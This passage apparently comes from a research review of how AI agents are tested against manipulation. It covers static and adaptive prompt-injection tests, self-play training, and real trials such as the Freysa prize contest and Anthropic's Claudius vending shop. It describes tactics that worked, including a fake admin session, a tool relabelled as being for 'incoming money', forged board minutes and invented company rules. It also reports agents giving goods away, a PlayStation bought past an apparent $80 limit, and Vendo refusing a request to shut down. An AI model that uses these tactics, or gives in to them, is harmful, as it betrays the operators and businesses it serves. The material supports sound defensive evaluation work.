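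Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injection can't succeed against such a system. The failure of the 12 defences they tested is therefore strong evidence against defences that try to recognise or ignore malicious text, but not against all defences.

Zhang and colleagues had a less convincing success in the web study when they retrained a filter called WARD on their attack pages. The attacks' success rate fell from about 90% to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for screenshot-only agents and 76.7% for the others. The success rates before retraining match those for the fixed pages, so the opponent apparently never had a chance to adapt to the retrained filter. In Go, retuning an old opponent was enough to defeat a program that had learned to beat it.

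### Static tests of goal retention

The same problem arises when the pressure is on the agent's goal. Several of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested resisted scripted pressure but drifted from their goal after taking over from a weaker agent that had already drifted.

For the purchasing agent, this would be like taking over from an agent that had already started approving $60 orders. The new agent might reject a seller's false claim about the limit but still treat the earlier orders as a guide to what the office allows.

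Finding this weakness didn't require an adaptive opponent, since the weaker agent's record is fixed and a tester can give it to every model. The scripted test missed the problem because it applied a different kind of pressure.

*POTEMKIN* (2026), a study of agents in false environments, found that models that resisted one kind of false environment were often vulnerable to another. An average score over both kinds would hide this. An adaptive opponent that could choose between them would presumably pick the one the agent handles worse, so the agent's lowest score is a better guide to its robustness than its average.

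### The case for static tests

Static tests take far fewer runs of the agent than adaptive ones. On Qwen, AgentDojo's stored attack takes fewer than 950 runs, one for each scenario, while AutoPI's full list took about 305,000. Static tests can therefore cover more cases, which makes their results more precise. If the true failure rate is 10%, a test with 420 cases will usually come within 3 percentage points of it, and a test with 40 cases within about 9.

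Fixed attacks are also good at catching regressions, which are failures introduced by an update. Suppose the purchasing agent's developer installs a new model and sends it the same 100 messages as before. The old version overpaid in response to three of them, and the new one overpays in response to eleven. If nine messages newly succeed and one no longer does, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The developer can read those nine messages to see what went wrong. With an adaptive opponent, the two versions would have received different messages, and a change in the opponent's own model could have caused the difference in results.

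A poor score against fixed attacks is reliable evidence of weakness. If an agent falls for 90% of a fixed set of pop-ups, as most of the web agents did, an extensive search for better ones adds little. A good score is much less informative, because it may only mean that the defence's designers had seen similar attacks.

Developers can reduce this problem by adding successful adaptive attacks to the stored set. But the Security Arena replays suggest that recorded attacks work best against the model they came from, so a set for comparing models should include attacks from several. The set also needs honest messages, because without them a filter like the retrained WARD would look perfect.

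| Kind of test | What it measures | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks | How often known attacks work, on the same cases for every model and date | One run per case, plus the work of replacing old attacks | Attacks unlike the stored ones |
| Scripted pressure on a goal | How far the agent moves from what it does without pressure | A run with pressure and one without | Other kinds of pressure, such as another agent's bad example |
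| Recorded adaptive attacks | Whether a known weakness is still there | One run per case, after somebody has paid for the original search | Weaknesses specific to models that the search didn't target |
| Automated adaptive opponent | How often a particular opponent succeeds within a stated attack budget | From 10 to 800 attempts per case in most of these studies | Techniques that the opponent neglects, and attacks beyond its ability or budget |
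| Human attackers | Whether anybody in a group can make the target fail | Over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges | The effect of one defence, unless the same people put equal effort into both versions |

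## Experiments in which the tested agent learns from its opponents

Most of the experiments so far tested an agent that could not learn from its defeats. Some researchers let the agent play against manipulators, train it on the results, and see whether it becomes harder to manipulate. The agent may, however, only get better at beating the opponents it has met. KataGo learned to beat every opponent in its training and then lost to a new one. Researchers mostly tested the bargaining rules drawn from lost games against the same opponents that had prompted them.

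### Navigators and billboards

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) places 250 copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, in a simplified New York. 150 of them are navigators, which try to reach a destination by naming the next place to go at each step. The other 100 are opponents, which earn advertising revenue by persuading navigators to pass billboards. A navigator doesn't know whether an agent it meets is another navigator or an opponent.

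After each simulation, the researchers labelled examples of the agents' behaviour as desirable or undesirable, and a larger model wrote more examples of both kinds. They then trained the agents to produce more output like the desirable examples and less like the undesirable ones, and ran the simulation again. They also trained the opponents. The paper describes ten rounds of this loop and gives results for the untrained model and generations 2 to 10.

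| Result for the 150 navigators | Untrained | Generation 8 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived without passing a billboard | 26 | 36 | 27 |
| Arrived after passing a billboard | 43 | 31 | 59 |
| Got lost without passing a billboard | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Got lost and passed a billboard | 71 | 75 | 55 |
| Total that arrived | 46.0% | 44.7% | 57.3% |
| Total that passed a billboard | 76.0% | 70.7% | 76.0% |

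Generation 10 had the highest success rate, 57.3%, but as many of its navigators passed a billboard as in the untrained group. Of its 17 additional arrivals compared with that group, 16 passed a billboard on the way. Generation 8 had the lowest billboard rate, 70.7%, and its navigators arrived slightly less often than untrained ones.

The fall from 76.0% to 70.7% is a difference of eight navigators and could easily be due to chance, especially since generation 8 was the best of nine. The rise in arrivals is larger, but it is also the best of nine results, and the success rate in generation 3 was only 42.0%. The opponents also changed between generations, so the billboard rate could have stayed flat because navigators and opponents both improved. Running the final navigators against the original opponents would help to separate changes in the navigators from changes in the opponents.

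The training may not have taught much about manipulation anyway. The prompts printed in the paper include a destination and an instruction to consider the other agent's suggestions, but nothing about billboards. The instructions for writing extra examples define a good move as one towards the destination. Training on such examples would be expected to improve navigation more than resistance to manipulation, which is roughly what happened.

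### Why resisting 90% of suggestions isn't enough

In every generation, navigators resisted more than 90% of the opponents' suggestions to visit a billboard. They could still fail often over a whole journey. A navigator that has a 90% chance of resisting each suggestion, independently of the others, would resist twelve in a row only 28% of the time (0.9¹²).

Repetition is probably not the whole explanation, though. Untrained navigators resisted 93.5% of suggestions. At that rate, each navigator would have to receive about 21 independent suggestions before only 24% of navigators had resisted them all, but the average journey had about nine steps.

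The two measures also count different things. A navigator counts as resisting a suggestion if its next move is to any other place, even if it visits the billboard two moves later. The billboard rate includes every visit, whatever caused it. In 317 of the 1,500 journeys, no opponent approached the navigator, yet it passed a billboard in 49.5% of those journeys.

The rate was 56.6% after one contact with an opponent and 94.8% after several. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the navigators are most vulnerable to sustained persuasion. They may be right, but the difference could also arise because lost navigators travel further, and so meet more opponents and pass more billboards by accident. The paper also reports that 84.6% of navigators that rejected an early bad suggestion were eventually manipulated. If "manipulated" means that they passed a billboard, this is about the same as the rate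 for all navigators that met an opponent, which was about 85%.

The researchers could settle much of this with a control run that sends the same navigators between the same places with no opponents in the city. The difference in billboard visits would show how much the opponents contributed.

### Ignoring honest advice

The navigators' resistance looks less impressive because they also rejected most honest advice. Untrained navigators ignored 88.2% of other navigators' suggestions to visit a safe place, and generation 10 navigators ignored 83.5%. They rejected opponents' advice only a little more often.

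If following an honest suggestion counts as a correct acceptance and following a billboard suggestion as a wrong one, the signal-detection measure d′ was about 0.3 before training, 0.6 in generation 8 and 0.5 in generation 10. Training may have helped slightly, but all three values are small compared with the d′ of 2.6 for the purchasing agent that judged offers well.

These figures probably overstate the navigators' mistrust, because ignoring honest advice isn't always a mistake. Two navigators may be heading for opposite ends of the city, so a safe place for one may be useless to the other. A better test would count only advice that shortens the listener's route.

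### Whether judge models can recognise manipulation

Sinha and colleagues also asked three language models to read journeys and score them from 1 to 5 for goal pursuit and for susceptibility to manipulation. They measured the judges' agreement on 200 journeys with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the judges agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. On an ordered scale like this one, scores of 1 and 5 count as a bigger disagreement than scores of 4 and 5. If chance would produce 2 units of disagreement on average and the judges show 1.6, alpha is 0.2.

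Alpha was 0.648 for goal pursuit, which is moderate agreement, and 0.204 for manipulation, which is poor. The researchers attribute the poor agreement to the difficulty of telling a harmless detour from a subtle manipulation, and they sensibly don't base strong claims on those scores.

The set-up probably made the judges' task harder than necessary. According to the printed template, the judges saw the navigator's moves and reasoning but not the messages from other agents. The scale also contradicts its heading, "Manipulation Susceptibility", because an agent that ignores every distraction gets a 5. A judge that followed the heading and one that followed the description would give opposite scores.

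Model judges agree more closely with human raters when the questions are narrower. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to judge whether the evidence an agent cited supported its stated reasons. On 60 cases, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of human raters. The correlation was 0.74 for the broader question of how far a reply advanced the user's task. No judge was needed to determine whether the agent had made the right decision, because a program compared its choice with a stored answer.

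Judge models may share the same mistakes, so agreement between them would not be enough to show that the scores are right. Comparing the scores with people's judgments, or with facts that a program can check, gives better evidence.

### Training against an opponent that doesn't learn

*Loyal Agents* trains agents to act for a client, such as a tenant negotiating rent. In half of the benchmark, the agent must make progress without revealing facts that would help the other side, such as the client's deadline. A second model tries to infer those facts from each reply, and the agent loses reward for any that the model recovers. In the other half, the agent chooses between options after reading genuine evidence mixed with manipulative claims, such as a false report that a product is about to run out.

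| Model | Private information leaked, before and after training | Correct decisions, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% → 19.0% | 53.7% → 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% → 5.6% | 58.6% → 71.3% |
| Marin 8B | 56.6% → 13.0% | 51.6% → 80.5% |

The agents achieved this while also giving the client more useful replies, so they were not just refusing to talk. The opponent's guesses seem to have helped the training, because leakage ended 22.6 percentage points higher when the researchers instead checked replies against a list of secrets, with no opponent trying to infer them.

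The two models tested kept 82.5% and 86.5% of their reduction in leakage when they faced a different opponent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. But neither opponent adapts. Huang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the opponents don't rephrase a question the agent has declined, as a landlord who failed to learn the tenant's deadline probably would. Each opponent also reads a reply only once and, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't combine small disclosures from several replies.

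The evidence on manipulation is weaker. The false claims were fixed in advance, one model wrote all of them, and every type of attack in the test also appeared in training. An agent could therefore do well by recognising that model's writing style. The researchers also didn't record what each agent would have chosen without the false claims, so some of the gain may come from better decision-making in general. Of 100 sampled replies from the trained Marin model, 19 gave a wrong decision based on genuine evidence, and only 3 gave one with ungrounded reasons.

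For the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, prompting improved decisions more than training did. The untrained model's accuracy rose to 73.2% when it was prompted to reason about its client's interests, compared with 65.7% after training.

### Training attacker and defender together

An opponent that learns should make it harder for the target to rely on one familiar defence. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one model plays both sides. The model rewrites a request as the attacker to disguise the request's purpose, then answers the rewritten version as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model scores the result, and the model learns from the score in both roles. The target is a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests, so the game tests whether it keeps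 to its safety rules rather than to an assigned task.

Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins points if the defender refuses a harmless one. A defender that refuses everything therefore loses about half of the contests.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would be safe against every prompt if training reached a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that a harmful answer scores below zero and a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If any prompt led to a harmful answer, the attacker could push the average below zero by sending that prompt every time, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium.

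This guarantee applies to an ideal end point, as judged by the scoring model. It assumes the attacker can send any prompt, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. Their training also uses rewards that the simple game in the proof leaves out.

They then ran three existing attack methods against the finished models. X-Teaming plans an attack over several messages, PAIR repeatedly refines a single prompt, and AutoDAN searches for an effective wording. The table gives attack success rates before and after training.

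| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% → 62% | 30% → 15% | 52% → 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% → 80% | 31% → 19% | 56% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76% → 66% | 22% → 11% | 17% → 11% |

All nine rates fell, which is good evidence that the models learned something useful against attackers they had not trained against. The models were still far from an equilibrium, since X-Teaming succeeded at least 62% of the time. In the training game the attacker sent one message and received one reply, which may explain why attacks over longer conversations remained so effective.

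The learning attacker's contribution is less clear. On one fixed set of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate for the 14B model was 74% before training, 51% after training on stored attacks and 37% after training with the attacker. On a set of well-known jailbreaks, the two kinds of training did about equally well (10.4% and 10.6%). The results for the three adaptive methods don't include a model trained on stored attacks, so they can't show which training gives better protection against an adaptive opponent.

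Rewarding helpful answers seems to have prevented blanket refusal. On a test of harmless requests that look dangerous, Llama 3.1 8B answered 92.4% before training and 94.8% afterwards. Another training method, LLM-LAT, nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the same model answering only 0.4% of the harmless requests.

*CoDeL* (2026) applies joint training to prompt injection. Attackers that adapted to the finished defender succeeded 8.1% of the time in one set of tests, compared with 18.9% against the best competing defence, and 12.4% of the time in a second set. Both sets use variations of the AgentDojo tasks on which the defender trained, so they test it against new attacks on a familiar kind of work. *DARWIN* (2026) reports a similar benefit for filters that learn alongside an attacker, but newly developed attacks still got past them.

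### From familiar games to new ones

An agent at work will meet unfamiliar tasks as well as new opponents in familiar ones. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games, including Werewolf, and tested it on three others. In training, the model first imitated winning players, then learned from its own wins and losses against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B.

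The trained model's win rate against Gemma rose from 33% to 81% in the training games, but only from 39% to 54% in the unseen ones. The 54% is generous because the researchers reported the version of the model that did best in the unseen games. A repeat of the same training reached 81% in the training games but fell back to 38% in the unseen ones, no better than the untrained model. Ten further runs, with half as many games in each training step and no selection of the best version, averaged 46% in the unseen games.

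More training also made the model worse at unfamiliar games. Extending the main run by a third raised the model's win rate to 86% in the training games but lowered it to 45% in the unfamiliar ones. A developer who looked only at the training games would have chosen the later version.

The results differ greatly between players who must find the liars (the majority side) and players who must lie (the hidden side). These figures combine all six games:

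| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After learning from results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against a new opponent | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden, against a new opponent | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The majority side's improvement carried over almost fully to the new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, which is encouraging for robustness because that side plays the role of the target. On the hidden side, learning from results brought no improvement against Qwen, so the lies learned this way seem to have worked mainly on Gemma. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also found that a trained player won between 72% and 96% of its games on the good side against unfamiliar models.

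But none of these new opponents had trained to beat the finished player, and the players in the study by He, Li and colleagues had a habit that such an opponent might exploit. Villagers learned to vote together, often by repeating one another's words. In one game, three villagers copied almost all of their seer's speech, and one repeated a sentence that mentioned her own name. They won because the seer was genuine. A werewolf that claimed to be the seer before the real one spoke might have gained their votes just as easily.

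### What a convincing test would need

To find out whether training has made an agent robust, a tester should freeze the agent and train a new opponent to beat it. The tester should also train a second opponent, with the same budget, against the untrained agent, because only the difference between the two opponents' results shows what the agent learned. The test should also include unfamiliar tasks and honest messages. None of the four main studies meets all these conditions.

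| Study | Opponent after training | Unfamiliar tasks | Check for excessive suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Opponents that had trained alongside the navigators | None: the same city | How often navigators follow honest advice |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues | A different model that doesn't adapt | A separate benchmark of loyalty to a client | Whether replies still advance the client's task |
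| Liu and colleagues | Existing attack methods that adapt | Other sets of requests, and longer conversations | Harmless requests that look dangerous |
| He, Li and colleagues | A different model that hadn't trained against the target | Three unseen games | No separate score, but players need to trust honest teammates |

Researchers should not use the unfamiliar tasks to choose which version of the agent to test. He, Li and colleagues recommend a separate set of games for that choice. Their failed attempt to repeat the training is also a good reason to run the whole process several times, because a single successful run may not be typical.

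Honest messages should resemble the dishonest ones as closely as possible. For the purchasing agent, half of the messages about a new spending limit could be genuine approvals from the manager's account and half could be forgeries. An agent that has only learned to distrust the word "approved" would then wrongly distrust the genuine approvals too.

The balance between the two kinds of error matters because most messages at work are honest. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 messages are dishonest, and training reduces the share of these that fool the agent from 10% to 1%. That prevents about one mistake per 1,000 messages. If the same training reduces the share of honest messages the agent accepts from 95% to 90%, it adds about 50 wrongful refusals. The training could still be worthwhile if the prevented mistake is a large fraudulent payment and each refusal takes only a minute of the manager's time.

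## Evidence from paid contests and agents running real shops

Agents have also faced people who stood to gain real money or free goods by fooling them. Most of these cases were loosely controlled demonstrations, but they offer a rough check on whether agents outside benchmarks fail in the same ways they fail in games.

### The Freysa contest

In November 2024, the developers of Freysa put a language-model agent in charge of a prize fund and invited the public to talk it into paying out. Participants paid for each message in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and the price rose during the contest. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, reports that 195 people sent 482 messages before one of them won about $45,000. By then a message cost $444.36.

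Willison found what he believes is the winning conversation in the site's source code. The winner imitated the start of a new session run by an administrator, claimed that the tool for approving transfers was for incoming money, and offered a donation. When the agent approved the "donation", it paid out the fund. The winner never asked it to stop guarding the money. An agent can fail this way while still pursuing its goal, because it has accepted a false account of what its tool does. In the bargaining games, an automated search later found a similar trick, telling the target that the screen showed the two players' shares swapped.

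Freysa's instructions and code were public, so participants could plan attacks around the exact names of its tools, which someone attacking a company's agent would usually have to guess.

The payout proves that a person could get this agent to break its most important rule, but it is weak evidence of how easy that was. One success in 482 messages is a rate of 0.2%. Even if every message had the same independent chance of success, a first success on the 482nd would be consistent with any chance between about 0.005% and 0.8%. The chances were also surely unequal. If the winner had written first, the contest might have ended after one message. The rising price gave late participants more reason to prepare carefully than early ones, which probably widened the differences. At the final price, a message was worth sending only if the sender thought it had at least a 1% chance of winning.

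### A shop in Anthropic's office

Freysa only had to refuse, but a shopkeeper also has to serve honest customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an early 2025 trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were to make a profit and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge and played the part of the wholesaler.

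Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes, and it let many of them use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Its largest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than they cost. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when almost every customer was on the staff, Claudius announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

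Few of these failures clearly involved deception. An employee can ask for a discount without lying, and a shopkeeper that agrees too readily is mostly bargaining badly. Claudius also missed profits when nobody was pressing it. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Although employees could talk it into lower prices, it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for dangerous instructions. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to say yes.

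Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers later changes to the shop. Claudius moved to newer models, ending with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Another agent, Seymour Cash, supervised it as chief executive. The shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss.

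Anthropic credits the compulsory research more than the supervisor, Seymour, for the shop's improvement. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop more than discounts. Seymour and Claudius used the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. The employees who shopped there had also begun to tire of asking for deals, which may explain some of the improvement.

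Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation, and Claudius still accepted unsupported claims. While staff were voting on a name for the chief executive, one employee told Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius believed this without evidence. Someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had won the job. The organisers had to take back control.

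### The Wall Street Journal's machine

Once employees had largely stopped trying to trick Claudius, Anthropic looked for testers it didn't control. In November 2025, it lent the shop to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the trial in an article that also ran in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a purchase by itself, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

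The newsroom began with the older model, Sonnet 3.7. It kept to its rules while only a handful of people could write to it, but Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, sent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a period of free goods that was meant to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing a person's identity and demanded that it stop charging, and it cut every price to zero.

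Claudius also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either somebody approved the order or the limit didn't work. By then the business had lost more than $1,000.

After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour as supervisor. This version rejected price cuts for a while. Long then produced a forged document stating that the shop was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun, along with minutes of an imaginary board meeting. In the minutes, the board suspended all for-profit sales and Seymour's authority to approve decisions. Claudius passed the documents on to Seymour, who accepted them after some discussion, and everything became free again.

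The forged minutes closely resemble the forged email that fools the purchasing agent. Long claimed that people entitled to change the agent's goal had already changed it, rather than arguing that lower prices would be good for business. Careful reading of the papers could have raised doubts, but only someone outside the conversation could have confirmed whether the board existed. Seymour should have provided a second check, but it had nothing better to rely on than the same papers.

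Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its instructions because weeks of messages had filled its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team of stress testers, added that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones customers use. The trial can't separate these explanations from each other or from Long's growing skill, because the new version faced people who had already practised on the old one for a week. Showing the same minutes to a fresh copy of the agent would be a simple test of the first explanation.

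### The results in 2026

A later newsroom had less success with forgery. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a conference. One of them used Claude to forge a letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior colleagues, and told Vendo to treat the request as official, but Vendo refused.

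This may be progress, but the two forgeries probably asked for different things. The Fortune staff had been requesting firearms and marijuana, and Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, took Vendo's refusal of the letter as evidence that people can't easily get illegal goods from an AI. Even the first Claudius turned down sensitive orders, so a forged letter asking for free snacks would have been a better comparison with the Journal's trial. The article also doesn't name Vendo's model.

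Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut down and hand control to a human. That is a sensible answer to a customer, but it would be worrying if Vendo also refused its operator. It had more obvious trouble handling dozens of requests at once: it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the conference.

Petersson told Fortune that he doubts humans could now run the machine at Anthropic much better. He has a business to promote, and the article gives no figures to support the claim. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French summary of the company's own account, reports that the vending machine first operated at a profit at the end of 2025, and that a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm initially lost money because of rent and wages. When Andon Labs opened its business-running platform, Pion, to outsiders in September 2026,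 *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a Russian news report, described the projects on it as still unprofitable. Those projects include the vending machines, so the two accounts are consistent only if the other projects' losses outweigh the machines' profits or the machines have become unprofitable again.

Profit is a poor measure of robustness because a shop can lose money without anyone deceiving its agent. Andon Labs gave the San Francisco shop's agent $100,000 and signed a lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Rent alone would use up that money in about 13 months. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) relays Andon Labs' account of the café's agent ordering 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, a mistake nobody had tricked it into making.

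### Agents trading real goods with each other

People were the opponents in all of these trials. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), by contrast, reports a week-long market, run in December 2025, in which agents dealt only with other agents. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent got $100 to spend. The agents then bargained on Slack without consulting their owners. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

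Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

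The owners barely noticed the difference between the two models, rating the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku deals at 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, but chance could easily produce that split.

Project Deal is the only one of these trials that supports a comparison between models, because of its random assignment. But it compares their playing strength, not their resistance to manipulation. Anthropic didn't make the market especially adversarial, and an agent that sells a bicycle too cheaply hasn't necessarily believed anything false. Anthropic notes that the price differences resemble those Zhu and colleagues found in simulated bargaining, so the advantage of stronger models seems to carry over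 from games to real goods. Project Deal didn't test whether resistance to lies carries over too.

### How well the games predicted these failures

The lies that worked on real agents look a lot like the ones that worked in bargaining games.

| Tactic | In bargaining games | Against Freysa or Claudius |
|---|---|---|
| False authority | A player poses as an official running the test | Minutes of an imaginary board meeting |
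| Invented rule | A fake treaty limits the price of beans | A fake company rule forbids charging; a payment tool is "for incoming money" |
| Special occasion | A climate crisis will soon make the beans worthless | A PlayStation is for marketing; snacks are for a company event |

The last example in each column comes from Huang and colleagues, who cite the Journal's machine as a real example of the absurd strategies they tested in their coffee market. The Soviet vending machine is absurd, but the board minutes resemble an ordinary forgery.

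The newsroom results also fit poorly with the coffee market finding that models resist plain appeals to authority, since the newsroom's agents gave in to a made-up rule and a forged board decision. Part of the reason may be that a seller in the coffee market has no boss, so nobody could plausibly order it to sell at a loss, whereas Claudius worked for an organisation that could change its instructions. Time may also have mattered, because the journalists had weeks to work on Claudius and the coffee market game allowed only five turns. If either explanation is right, short games between two strangers may underestimate how well false authority works on an agent with an employer.

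Unlike the rules of Werewolf, the instructions that Anthropic published from the first trial contain no warning that anyone might lie. Claudius's failures are therefore better evidence of how agents behave at work than the mistakes of a villager in Werewolf.

This evidence doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody published a count of the attempts that Claudius resisted, and a journalist is much more likely to write about a free PlayStation than about a refused discount. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, all in the offices of AI companies or related firms, and the Journal's staff were trying to break theirs. An ordinary office would presumably produce far fewer attacks per customer, but failures there might go unreported, since even the participants in Project Deal didn't notice when their agents got worse prices.

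The market in Project Deal could be adapted to measure how much honest participants lose to deception, which the shops can't measure. Its organisers could choose half of the markets at random, add a few agents instructed to deceive to those markets, keep the goods and budgets the same in both halves, and compare how much the honest participants gain in each. Randomly assigning different models to the participants, as Anthropic did, would also show which models lose the most to the deceivers.
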